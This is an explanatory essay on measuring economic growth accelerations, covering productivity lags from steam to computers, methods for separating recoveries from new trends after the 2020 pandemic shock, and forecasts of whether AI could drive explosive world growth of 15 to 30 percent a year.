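James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water wheels until 1830. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned so much coal that water remained cheaper for many purposes. High-pressure engines used less than half as much coal as Watt's, but they became worthwhile in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The yearly cost of a unit of steam power fell from about £20 in 1830 to £8 in 1870. Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect on growth about 80 years after Watt's engine, compared with a delay of about 40 years for electricity in the United States.

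By this standard, computers raised productivity quickly. They contributed 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth from 1974 to 1990, half of the total and well above steam's contribution in its best period. Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which they can't do for steam engines, but Crafts's rough figures suggest that this accounts for less than 0.2 points. So computers were already showing up in the productivity statistics when Solow made the remark. Crafts suggests the real paradox may be that people expected so much of them. But the estimates leave out spillovers from both technologies, and steam's were probably larger after 1850.

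Some of the delay may also be measurement error. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2020) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a general purpose technology requires firms to redesign their work, train people and develop new products. National accounts mostly omit these investments.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It gets a new computer system and assigns ten workers to reorganize the business around it. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity appears to fall by 10 percent, although the ten workers are creating something of lasting value. The next year everyone returns to ordinary work, and the improved business produces 105 units. Productivity appears to jump by 17 percent, because the accounts include the extra output but not the earlier investment that made it possible. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips below its true path and later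 rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues correct for such investment in hardware and software and estimate that American TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The gap grew by about 0.3 points a year, far too little to explain away the slowdown after 2004.

The J-curve makes early evidence about a technology harder to interpret. Heavy spending with no visible return is consistent with both a large future payoff and wasted money. To tell them apart, researchers need an independent estimate of what firms are building. Without one, people could attribute disappointing growth to the J-curve indefinitely.

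### Why world growth barely registered the revival

The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so one extra percentage point of American growth adds about a quarter of a point to world growth. That is a fifth of the standard deviation of annual world growth between 1990 and 2019.

A change of a quarter of a percentage point is almost impossible to find in yearly world growth figures. During the revival, the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 and the recession of 2001 moved world growth by much more than that. In a nine-year average, a one-sided 5 percent test would have about a 15 percent chance of detecting the change, even if the old average were known exactly and each year's growth were independent of the others. The test would need more than 140 years of data to have an 80 percent chance.

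Other countries did not add enough to the revival to make it visible in world growth. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides on the same theory, found that productivity growth was slower after 2004 than before it in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia the rate fell from 2.2 to 1.2 percent a year. But the search for breaks in the world series after 1973 found none in the 1990s or 2000s.

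Growth in the United States would have to rise by about four percentage points, roughly four times the size of the productivity revival, to raise world growth by one point without faster growth in other countries. Even a rise of that size would take at least nine years to detect reliably in the world figures.

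## The pandemic fall and rebound of 2020 and 2021

World output fell by 2.88 percent in 2020, when governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of COVID-19. It grew by 6.35 percent in 2021, according to the World Bank figures that Worldometer reproduces. The fall was the largest since the series began in the 1960s, and the growth that followed was the fastest since 1973. The causes of both are well known, so the episode is a good test of any method for telling a recovery from a new trend.

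The simplest method, comparing a year's growth with the past average, fails because it would count the 2021 rebound as a break. Between 1990 and 2019, growth averaged 3.0 percent with a standard deviation of 1.19 points. Growth in 2021 was 2.8 standard deviations above that average. If growth followed a bell curve, a rate at least that high would occur about once in 400 years. It was also well above 5.0 percent, the threshold for a break in a one-sided 5 percent test.

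The test treats each year as unrelated to the one before, but growth was high in 2021 because it had been so low in 2020, about five standard deviations below average. Part of the link is arithmetic, since yearly growth compares the average output of two years. Suppose an economy produces 100 units in every quarter except one, when a lockdown reduces output to 88. Average output is 97 that year and 100 the next, so measured growth is 3.1 percent, although output has been flat since the lockdown ended.

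The fall was also unusually widespread. Output per person fell in close to 90 percent of economies in 2020, compared with 60 percent in 2009, according to the World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026). Because output fell in so many countries at once and they then reopened together, few of the national swings canceled out in the world average.

Including these two years in the baseline also makes later surges harder to detect, because it raises the standard deviation from 1.19 to 1.67 points and the one-year threshold from 5.0 to 5.7 percent. By the earlier formula, a lasting one-point rise would then take about 17 years to detect instead of nine. Excluding them keeps the test sensitive but assumes that no similar shock will happen during the test.

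### Averaging over the fall and the rebound

One correction is to average growth over both years. Output in 2021 was 3.3 percent higher than in 2019, or only 1.6 percent growth a year. That is about one and a half standard deviations below normal for a two-year average.

An average growth rate that includes the rebound has to start from 2019, the last year before the fall. Growth from 2019 to 2023 averaged 2.3 percent a year. Starting from 2020 raises the average to 4.1 percent, which looks like an acceleration because it counts the rebound but not the fall.

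The rebound also does not trigger a false alarm in the cumulative sum, the running total of departures from the old average. When set to detect a rise, with the same half-point allowance as before, the sum reaches 2.85 in 2021, well below the alarm threshold of 5, and then declines.

Averaging can hide a real acceleration that begins during a recovery. For growth to average 3 percent over 2020 and 2021, it would have had to reach 9.2 percent in 2021. A new technology could therefore have added nearly three percentage points to growth that year, and the two-year average would still have looked normal.

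### Comparing output with its old path

Another correction is to compare the level of output with its pre-shock trend. Growth is a recovery effect if it only narrows the gap, but needs some other explanation if it takes output above the trend.

If world output had kept growing by 3 percent a year after 2019, it would have been 6.1 percent above its 2019 level by 2021. Actual output was 5.7 percent below that path in 2020 and 2.6 percent below it in 2021, so the rebound closed more than half of the gap. Growth then returned to about 3 percent, and in 2023 output was still 2.6 percent below the path.

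Economists can also compare output with a forecast made before the shock instead of a trend line. The World Bank's *Global Monthly June 2021* (2021) compared its latest estimates with its projections from January 2020. A forecast can allow for changes that a straight line leaves out, such as an aging workforce. But *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found strong evidence that expectations of growth were too optimistic before financial crises. If a forecast is too optimistic, part of the shortfall from it is output that the economy would not have produced even without the shock.

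Small differences in the assumed trend greatly change the estimated shortfall. If normal growth after 2019 was 2.5 percent a year instead of 3 percent, output in 2023 was only 0.7 percent below its path. An analyst who assumes too steep a path will mistake new growth for recovery, and the error grows every year. The assumed trend also determines whether postwar Germany's recovery ended in 1961 or was still under way in 1973.

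### The prior-peak rule

The prior-peak rule avoids the choice of a trend by measuring growth against the highest output of any earlier year:

growth over the prior peak = output this year / highest earlier output − 1

This rule gives an unremarkable 3.3 percent for 2021. Macao's growth of 75.3 percent in 2023 would not count, since it was only a partial recovery. The rule is simple and hard to dispute, so it suits forecasting questions such as Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020).

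The protection matters most after a deep fall. If output falls by a fraction *f*, it must grow by *f*/(1 − *f*) to regain its old level, which is more than *f* because growth starts from a smaller base. The table shows the growth required if output recovers in the year after the fall.

| Fall in the first year | Growth that regains the old peak | Growth that regains a 3 percent trend |
|---|---|---|
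| 2.9% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| 13% | 14.9% | 21.9% |
| 23% | 29.9% | 37.8% |

An economy that regains its old peak after a 13 percent fall therefore grows by about 15 percent. After a 23 percent fall, it grows by about 30 percent, the rate that defines explosive growth. Under the prior-peak rule, both recoveries count as zero growth. A return to the 3 percent trend counts as 6.1 percent growth in every row, because it includes two years of normal growth since the peak.

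The rule gives less protection the longer output stays down, because the trend keeps rising. If output returns to a 3 percent trend *n* years after its peak, growth over the peak is 1.03^*n* − 1, or 15.9 percent after five years and 30.5 percent after nine. So if world output stayed at or below its old peak for about five years and then returned to trend in a single year, growth measured by the rule would exceed 15 percent without any new technology.

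World output is unlikely to stay below an earlier peak for five years and then recover fully in one. Since the early 1960s, yearly output has never been below an earlier peak for two years in a row. A full recovery in one year would also be hard after five lost years, because many firms would have closed and many workers would have moved or lost skills. Such a fall and rebound is easier to imagine in a single country after a war or blockade.

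The rule can also miss a real surge that follows a slump. After a 13 percent fall, output must grow by 32 percent to end 15 percent above its old peak, and after a 23 percent fall, it must grow by 69 percent to end 30 percent above. If AI caused 30 percent growth in the year after a 13 percent slump, growth under the rule would be only 13 percent.

An economy can pass its old peak without ever returning to its earlier trend. For this reason, the Bank of Finland Bulletin says that Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's measure of recovery from crises, the time output takes to regain its peak, gives an incomplete picture. World output passed its old peak in 2021 but was still below the 3 percent path two years later.

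### A filter for lasting accelerations

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, combined the old peak with other conditions to find lasting accelerations in individual countries. Their method, which appeared in a journal in 2005, became a standard benchmark. An episode counts as an acceleration if it meets three conditions:

- output per person grows by at least 3.5 percent a year over eight years
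- this rate is at least two points higher than the rate before the episode
- output per person ends at least as high as in any year up to the start of the episode

The last condition is there "to rule out cases of pure recovery". They estimated each growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of output per person over the eight years, so that an odd first or last year affects the result less. When several neighboring years qualified as the start, they chose the one where a bend in the line fitted the data best.

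The filter found 83 accelerations in a sample of 110 countries that began between 1957 and 1992. A typical country had about a 25 percent chance of starting one in any decade. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points, which left output almost 40 percent higher at the end of the episode than it would otherwise have been.

Hausmann and colleagues chose fixed thresholds over statistical significance because the same acceleration could pass a significance test in a country with steady growth and fail it in a volatile one. They call their thresholds "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary". They found 125 episodes with a five-year horizon and 37 with a ten-year horizon. Raising the minimum growth rate from 3.5 to 4 percent reduced the count from 83 to 68.

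The choice of data mattered too. Ten of the 56 episodes that could be checked against World Bank figures did not appear in them. In one dataset Haiti's output per person grew by 12.7 percent a year after 1990, and in the other it shrank by 5 percent a year.

Some recoveries still pass the filter. Five of Europe's 12 accelerations began in the 1950s, when, as Hausmann and colleagues note, the region was recovering from the war. Argentina's output per person shrank by 3.1 percent a year in the seven years before 1990 and then grew by 6.1 percent a year, one of the largest accelerations in the sample. Growth over both periods averaged only about 1.5 percent a year.

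Short bursts of growth can also pass the filter. De Haan et al. (2024) criticize it for relying on period averages, which can combine occasional high growth with years of low or negative growth. For example, if output per person jumped by 20 percent halfway through the eight years and was otherwise flat, the fitted line would still rise by 3.5 percent a year.

The pandemic rebound falls far short of the thresholds. Even measured from the low point of 2020, world output per person grew by only about 2.7 percent a year up to 2025. But the thresholds are too demanding for the world as a whole, because booms in different countries rarely coincide. Even the height of the postwar boom would fail, when world output per person grew by 3.2 percent a year between 1962 and 1969.

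The filter is also slow, since a surge that began in 2027 could not qualify until the figures for 2034 were available. A surge that did qualify might still not last. Hausmann and colleagues followed 69 of their episodes for roughly another ten years and found that output per person shrank in 16 and grew by less than 2 percent a year in another 16.

### Whether lost output comes back

The economist Milton Friedman suggested in 1964 that an economy normally regains nearly all the output it loses in a recession. In his "plucking model", as AIER recounts, output moves along a ceiling, which is the most the economy can produce, and recessions occasionally pull it down like a plucked string. The further output falls, the more strongly it rebounds.

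*New Support for Friedman's Plucking Model* (Economist's View, 2006) contrasts Friedman's model with the usual picture, in which output swings above and below its trend and a boom can cause a slump by pushing output too high. In Friedman's model, the size of a slump predicts the size of the recovery, but the size of an expansion doesn't predict the next slump.

*A Plucking Model of Business Cycles* (Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2019) found this pattern in American unemployment. After unemployment rose, it fell by a similar amount, but the size of a fall did not predict the size of the next rise.

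World output shows some of the same pattern. The World Bank counts five global recessions since 1960, defined as years in which world output per person fell. The table uses Worldometer's yearly figures, except the 2025 figure, which comes from the World Bank.

| Recession | Fall in output per person | Growth the next year | Five years after the recession, compared with the year before it |
|---|---|---|---|
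| 1975 | 1.3% | 3.3% | +9.3% |
| 1982 | 1.5% | 0.8% | +7.4% |
| 1991 | 0.5% | 0.4% | +5.8% |
| 2009 | 2.6% | 3.2% | +7.6% |
| 2020 | 3.8% | 5.5% | about +10% |

The correlation between the fall and the next year's growth is 0.87. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the recessions of 1975 and 1982 were almost equally deep but had very different rebounds. Still, the record rebound after the deepest fall in the table was about what Friedman's model would predict.

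A strong first year doesn't mean that output returns to its old path. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, concluded that recessions of every type leave permanent losses, including those caused by shocks from abroad or small policy mistakes. Their earlier study of 190 countries had estimated the following lasting losses of output:

- 5 percent after a balance of payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency
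- 10 percent after a banking crisis
- 15 percent when both happened together

Their 2008 paper found a partial rebound after civil wars but no significant rebound after financial crises.

In *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, Coen Teulings and Nick Zubanov questioned the method behind these estimates. Economists usually estimate how growth in one year depends on growth in earlier years, then apply the equation repeatedly to trace the effect of a crisis. If the equation is slightly wrong, the error can build up with each step. They instead estimated the effect at each later date directly, using data from 99 countries between 1974 and 2001. They too found that an average banking crisis reduced output by around 10 percent, with little sign of recovery. Since a different method gave much the same answer, the case for lasting losses is fairly strong, at least for banking crises.

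The evidence on unemployment doesn't contradict this. People can return to work while output per worker remains lower than it would have been, because firms invested less during the slump or productive businesses closed. Friedman's ceiling may move down, in which case the plucking model is a good guide only to the first year or two after a recession, not to the level output eventually reaches.

### How much of the pandemic loss remains

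The pandemic did much less lasting damage to world output than the financial crisis did. According to the World Bank, world output per person in 2025 was about 1 percent below its 2010–2019 trend. Five years after the 2009 recession, the shortfall was roughly six times as large. This fits Cerra and Saxena's finding that financial crises are especially hard to recover from, but governments in advanced economies also spent far more to support the recovery after 2020.

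Some of the difference comes from the choice of trend. The World Bank measured the earlier shortfall against growth from 1999 to 2008, which included a boom. With a trend of 1.8 percent a year in both cases, output per person was about 3.4 percent below trend in 2014 and 1.3 percent below in 2025. The second recovery still looks better, but by a much smaller margin.

Total output is further below its pre-pandemic path than output per person is, because population growth has slowed from about 1.2 percent a year in the 2010s to 0.9 percent in the early 2020s. Measured against a trend of 1.8 percent growth a year, the gap in output per person narrowed from 2.2 percent in 2021 to 1.6 percent in 2023, while the gap in total output didn't narrow. A recovery doesn't reverse slower population growth, so output per person is the better measure of what remains to be regained.

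The remaining loss is mostly in poorer countries. Output per person in advanced economies was mostly back on trend in 2025, but in emerging and developing economies it was about 4 percent below trend, and in more than a quarter of them it was still lower than in 2019. Richer countries also differed from one another. Voronoi, using IMF data from April 2025, put American output in 2025 about 4 points above its pre-pandemic trend and the euro area's 2.8 points below. China's was 7.4 points below, but this probably exaggerates the loss, because the trend line is based on earlier growth, which had been slowing for years before the pandemic.

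The world shows little sign of making up the rest soon. The United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2026) put growth in 2025 at 2.8 percent, below the 2010 to 2019 average of 3.2 percent, and warned that growth could stay persistently slower. In October 2026 the IMF forecast growth of 3.1 percent for the year, down from 3.5 percent in 2025, as war in the Middle East raised energy prices, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026).

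The IMF (2026) did not expect a quick rebound from the war either. In April, it estimated that even a short conflict would lower growth in 2026 from 3.4 to 3.1 percent. It forecast growth of 3.2 percent in 2027 with or without the war, so it expected the world to regain none of the lost output that year.

Recovery from the pandemic can therefore explain very little of any future surge. Closing the remaining gap in output per person in a single year would raise that year's growth by about one percentage point. A return of total output to a path of 3 percent annual growth, which is roughly 3 percent above output in 2025, would raise growth by about three percentage points, and only once. Growth of 10 percent in 2027 would need another explanation.

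## Growth thresholds in AI forecasts since 2018

Annual world economic growth has never reached 7 percent in the World Bank's data. Since 2018, AI forecasters have defined the biggest AI milestones by annual growth of 15 to 30 percent.

Many of these forecasters wanted to predict "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. People could disagree about whether a given system qualified, so the forecasters used growth in gross world product (GWP) as a measure. Growth had risen roughly tenfold by the twentieth century, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, which made another tenfold rise a natural test. Statisticians already publish the figures, and a growth threshold doesn't require forecasters to specify which jobs AI will do.

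The definition also made economic evidence relevant to forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated in a draft report that transformative AI had about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80 percent chance by 2100. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether economic evidence ruled out its arrival by 2100. If growth were sure to stay near 3 percent until 2100, AI that causes growth of 20 to 30 percent could not arrive before then. Davidson found no good reason to be certain that growth would stay that low.

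### The thresholds compared

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a growth test to settle a dispute about how suddenly AI would change the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because people usually build a weaker version of a technology before a powerful one, and weaker AI would already speed up growth. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 18.9 percent a year (2^(1/4) − 1).

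Cotra's threshold was growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, and Davidson's was 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also used 30 percent but measured growth against the highest output of any earlier year. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, used 15 percent, also measured against that peak.

| Threshold | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Compared with |
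|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 15% | 5.0 years | highest earlier year |
| Christiano | 18.9% on average | 4 years | four years earlier |
| Cotra | 20–30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years | previous year |
| Davidson | 30% | 2.6 years | previous year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 30% | 2.6 years | highest earlier year |

All of these rates are far outside normal variation, since even 15 percent is ten standard deviations above the 1990–2019 average. Recovery from a collapse is a bigger problem for definitions without the prior-peak rule. If a catastrophe halved world output and the world regained it over four years, Christiano's four-year doubling would occur without any new technology.

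Cotra's definition, as Kokotajlo quotes it in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, requires that the AI be able to speed up growth tenfold if people use it wherever it would be profitable. An AI could therefore be transformative while regulation or slow adoption kept actual growth at 3 percent. In that case, world growth figures couldn't show whether the threshold had been reached.

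Growth of 30 percent a year would be like fitting ten years of ordinary progress into each year. Electrification took about 70 years in Britain and the United States, from 1880 to 1950, and Davidson calculates that it would have taken seven at ten times the speed. A tournament forecaster who expects a single year of 15 percent growth is predicting something much less extreme than decades at 30 percent.

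Christiano's test can also mislead about how gradual AI progress is. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts small, it can grow very fast for years before it much affects total output. If it quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3 percent, total growth could run at 4, 5, 12 and 36 percent in successive years and reach 100 percent in the fifth. Output would have risen by only two-thirds in the four years before the doubling began, so this would count as a fast takeoff. If the AI part only tripled each year, the takeoff would always count as slow.

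Past growth has mostly followed the slow pattern, in which output doubles over one period before it doubles over a period a quarter as long. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for exceptions and found apparent ones only before 3000 BCE, and the output figures for that era are largely assumptions.

### How AI could make growth accelerate

Until about 1880, higher output led to more people and so to more ideas. This stopped when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI that could replace human workers would restart it, because people could use output to buy more AI workers.

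Davidson illustrates the difference with laptops. A billion new laptops, given to the people who can use them best, would raise output a good deal. After ten billion, another billion would add almost nothing, because no one would be left to use them. If AI could do the work that a person does with a laptop, the world could keep adding workers along with laptops.

The growth accounting equation gives a rough size for this effect. If capital's share of income is 0.3, doubling capital with the same number of workers raises output by about 23 percent (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). Doubling capital and labor together doubles output. The economy then has twice as much to invest, and the returns on that investment don't fall.

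Whether growth then stays constant or accelerates depends on research. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as *Y* = *A* × *K*^β, where *K* includes AI workers as well as machines, and *A* is productivity. They use an estimate for the United States which implies that doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25 percent. Doubling both *K* and research effort therefore multiplies output by 2^(β + 0.32). If β is above 0.68, output more than doubles and growth accelerates, even though new ideas become harder to find as *A* rises.

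They also consider a world without technological progress, in which growth comes only from investing in more AI workers and machines. The growth rate then depends mainly on what an AI worker costs. Their best guess is that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and that much computing power would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price, output would grow by 30 percent a year if people saved a fifth of it, as Western countries have done in the past.

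That estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. In the same model, growth is proportional to the cost of an AI worker raised to the power −0.7. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the high end of the estimates, growth falls from 30 to about 6 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that hardware prices were halving roughly every 2.5 years. At that pace, a tenfold fall in price would take about eight years, so a higher estimate for the brain would delay explosive growth more than prevent it. However, they leave out the cost of robots and any rise in chip prices from the extra demand.

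Both results require AI that can replace people in almost all work, including research, starting businesses and running factories. According to Davidson, if AI took over only production or only research, growth would still be explosive under some realistic assumptions but not others.

### Tasks that stay slow

The economist Benjamin Jones called 30 percent growth very unlikely in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report. His main reason was that an economy depends most on the things it is bad at, often called bottlenecks or weak links. He had developed the argument with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones in an earlier paper on AI and growth.

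Farming was once about half of the American economy but is now only a couple of percent of GDP, even though one Illinois farmer with a single combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018. Food became so cheap that further improvements in farming barely raise total output. The price of computing has fallen even faster, but American growth did not speed up for long. People spend a growing share of their income on things that improve slowly, such as health care and travel.

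Jones doubts that automating every task would be enough. AI could replace every driver, but adding more self-driving cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Someone would have to invent a much faster way to travel to shorten the trip. Invention has bottlenecks too. If testing an AI's theories required a larger particle collider, people would have to build one first.

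How much bottlenecks matter depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists describe this with a parameter, ρ:

output = (average of inputs^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the tasks that get the fewest inputs limit output, more severely the further ρ is below zero. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks, while a fraction *f* of the tasks still needs people. If the people already doing those tasks stay in them and get no extra help, output is multiplied by *f*^(1/ρ). If the people AI displaces join them, output is multiplied by *f*^((1−ρ)/ρ), the formula Erdil and Besiroglu use.

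| Tasks AI takes over | ρ | Output multiple if displaced workers stay idle | Output multiple if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | −2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 90% | −0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 90% | −1 | 10 | 100 |
| 90% | −2 | 3.2 | 32 |

Jones calculated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income per person by only 50 percent. Davidson replied that output would quadruple with a standard ρ of −0.5. If displaced workers can't move to the remaining tasks, Jones's figure corresponds to a ρ of about −1.7, a much more severe bottleneck. But if they can move, output at least doubles for any negative ρ, because twice as many people do the remaining work. Jones's figure is therefore more plausible for the first few years, before people have retrained, than for the long run.

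The right value of ρ is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of −1.2 to −0.14 from studies of how easily American firms substitute machines for workers, which is somewhat different from how easily cheap software can make up for a shortage of nurses. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against taking "infinitely productive" literally. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-level AI workers, few compared with the human workforce.

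A large rise in output produces explosive growth only if it happens quickly. A fourfold rise means growth of 30 percent a year if it takes a little over five years, but only 7 percent if it takes twenty. A hundredfold rise could take more than seventeen years and still average 30 percent a year.

Jones also questioned the historical argument. Growth increased tenfold if the earlier rate was 0.3 percent but a hundredfold if it was 0.03 percent, so the ratio is a poor guide. History clearly shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to the earlier rate, but imagined an economist in 1600 using the same reasoning to wrongly dismiss 3 percent growth. This is a good reply to someone who thinks 30 percent growth is impossible, but it gives little reason to expect growth that fast.

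Davidson and Jones came closer to agreement on how long such growth could last. At 30 percent a year, output per person would rise about 700-fold in 25 years (Jones used a slightly shorter doubling time and got 1,000). Jones found a decade of such growth more plausible than a sustained period. Davidson also thought it less likely the longer it went on, but argued that part of it could come from raising everyone to living standards that already exist. Raising average output per person from $10,000 a year to the $1 million that some rich people consume would be a hundredfold increase, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth. Jones objected that most countries fail to adopt existing technology, usually because of problems such as corruption and conflict, and that nobody had explained how AI would solve them.

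### Physical limits, regulation and slow adoption

Davidson considers physical limits one of the strongest objections to explosive growth. If energy use rose in step with output, ten years of 30 percent growth would require about 14 times as much energy. New computers also need raw materials, and mines take time to open. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that land and energy could hold growth back but reply that critics rarely calculate how fast the economy could grow before the limits apply. Their reply puts the burden of proof on the critics, but the optimists haven't shown that supplies could expand fast enough either.

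Governments could also slow growth by restricting the training of large models or requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards for allowing AI would be large. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. People smuggled machines and blueprints out anyway, and England eventually repealed the laws.

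Jones expects opposition inside countries too, because pilots, doctors and aircraft owners would lose from technologies that made their work or aircraft obsolete, and many of them have political influence. Davidson replied that if one region let AI and robots automate its economy, others would probably follow, or that region would in time produce most of the world's output. If the United States grew by 30 percent a year and everyone else by 3 percent, world growth would reach 15 percent after about three and a half years when countries are weighted at market exchange rates, and after six and a half with PPP weights.

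People may also take a long time to use AI well, even if no one tries to stop them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities, though they expect those capabilities to improve quickly. A technology that eventually raised output tenfold would add 26 percent a year if it took ten years to spread, but only 6 percent if it took forty.

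In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, delays of a few years in putting investment to use make little difference, but delays of decades, which they concede are possible, would matter a great deal. Steam and electricity both took decades to raise growth noticeably, although computers took less time. Unlike steam engines, AI systems might also help firms reorganize to use them.

### What forecasters expect

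Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 25 percent, with a lower bound of 10 percent. The lower bound assumes at least a 30 percent chance that human-level AI arrives in time and at least a one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. He considered stagnation more likely, at about 40 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent.

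Most other forecasters have given much lower figures. Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), discusses a survey of economic experts who expected output per person to grow an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100. Each expert thought average growth was at least 90 percent likely to stay below 5 percent. But no one had asked them about AI or explosive growth, and they had seen growth data only for the twentieth century.

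In the 2022 tournament, 89 experts on AI and other global risks and 80 "superforecasters" estimated the chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 percent in at least one year by 2100. The superforecasters were people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. Their median estimate was 2.75 percent, and the experts' was 19 percent (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

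The expert median is fragile because few experts answered that question. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, 58 experts gave a median chance of 10 percent that growth would cross the threshold by 2100, while 78 superforecasters gave 3 percent. The wording also mattered. When asked in the same survey for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined by the same 15 percent threshold, the median expert gave 16 percent, even though the chance by 2100 should be at least as high as the chance by 2070. The AI specialists among them gave 15 percent for 2070 and 5 percent for 2100.

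The superforecasters' median forecast was a 75 percent chance that by 2100 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. But they mostly doubted that AGI would make output grow so fast.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the two questions for the United States. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone forecast average GDP growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, then did so again assuming "rapid" AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

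| Group | Growth to 2050, overall view | Growth to 2050, rapid AI progress | Median 10th to 90th percentile, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Every group's overall growth forecast for 2030 was close to 2.5 percent. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, but even when told to assume it, most predicted growth no faster than in the United States after the Second World War. Their most common reason was that new technologies take decades to spread. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, aging populations, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

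Experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI would improve. Faster AI progress since the survey would therefore settle only part of the argument. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, which made little difference.

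These forecasts imply almost no visible change in world growth. If rapid AI progress raised American growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, as the economists expect, and other countries did not speed up too, world growth would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point at market exchange rates, as it did in the productivity revival of the late 1990s.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, are higher but less consistent. In June 2026, 36 forecasters gave a median of 4.39 percent on *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (Barnett 2020), with a middle range of 2.86 to 6.01 percent. The median had been 3.79 percent in November 2025. Growth of 4.39 percent would be high but within normal variation. On another question, 52 forecasters expected the highest growth rate of the century to be 11.3 percent.

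The median forecast of 11.3 percent for the century's peak growth rate is hard to reconcile with Metaculus's forecasts of explosive growth. In October 2025, 114 forecasters on the site gave January 2055 as the median date by which world output would first exceed 130 percent of any earlier year's. That implies that growth of at least 30 percent is about as likely as not by 2055, while the 11.3 percent median implies that growth above even that lower rate is no more likely than not by 2100.

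Metaculus forecasts of what would follow human-level AI also conflict. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 174 forecasters put the chance of a year of 30 percent growth within 15 years at 58 percent. In *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), the median forecast by October 2025 was that 3.4 years would pass after AGI before output was 25 percent above any earlier year. But in *Five years after AGI* (2024), the median forecast for growth was only 9.45 percent in June 2025, and it had fallen to 6.01 percent by June 2026.

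Some of the gap arises because different people answer each question, and at different times. Some may think of AGI as a system that passes certain tests, and others as one that can do every job. A single Metaculus figure is weak evidence about what informed people expect. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that output won't exceed 130 percent of its earlier peak before 2043. In December 2024, the 37 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave him an 84 percent chance of winning.

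### How accurate the tournament's AI forecasts were

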